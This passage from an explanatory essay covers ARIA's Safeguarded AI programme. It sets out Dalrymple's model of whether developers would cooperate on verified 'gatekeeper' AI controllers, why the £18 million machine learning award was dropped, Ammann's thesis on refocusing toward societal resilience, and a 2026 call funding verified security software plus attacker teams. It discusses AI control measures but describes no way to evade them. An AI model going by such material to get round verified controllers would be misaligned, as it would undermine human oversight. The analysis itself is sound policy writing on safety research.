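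The result depends heavily on that 50 per cent, which Dalrymple chose as the least confident assumption. A developer who puts the chance of an accident at 10 per cent expects 0.9 from breaking the agreement. Guaranteed systems would then have to deliver about 75 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI to make cooperation worthwhile over the same ten years. The 5 per cent target is therefore enough only if developers are very worried about accidents.

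ARIA never ran the experiment on competitiveness. It had planned to award £18 million to a non-profit for the machine learning work, and had funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for the main award, it stopped the selection. Dalrymple said ARIA would more likely than not have selected none of the teams. AI companies' own models had improved faster than expected, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable.

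In a new thesis from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann gives two reasons for the change. One is AI's fast progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million into tooling. The other is that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple as director.

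The first reason shows how hard it is for a verified alternative to keep up, since progress elsewhere overtook part of the programme's plan less than two years after it began. It doesn't show that verified controllers perform worse than unverified ones, because nobody compared them. If anything, better models weaken the case against verification, since they can write the proofs.

The second reason supports the third premise more directly. ARIA says it had hoped companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but that this hypothesis has turned out to be false. This is a funder's judgement about politics and markets, not a measurement, but it is more credible because it goes against what ARIA had hoped.

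Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The main obstacle to verifying larger systems was the amount of work the proofs took, and AI can now do much of that work. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

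In May 2026, ARIA offered teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified security software, and £2 million to £3 million for a team to attack the results, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). That call closed in July. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the winners will be announced in the coming months and invites further proposals on a rolling basis, for work in eight-week cycles. The programme ends in late 2027, and by then it may have shown that organisations will adopt verified software. That would not show whether a verified system can compete with a more capable AI agent, because a verified firewall competes with other firewalls.
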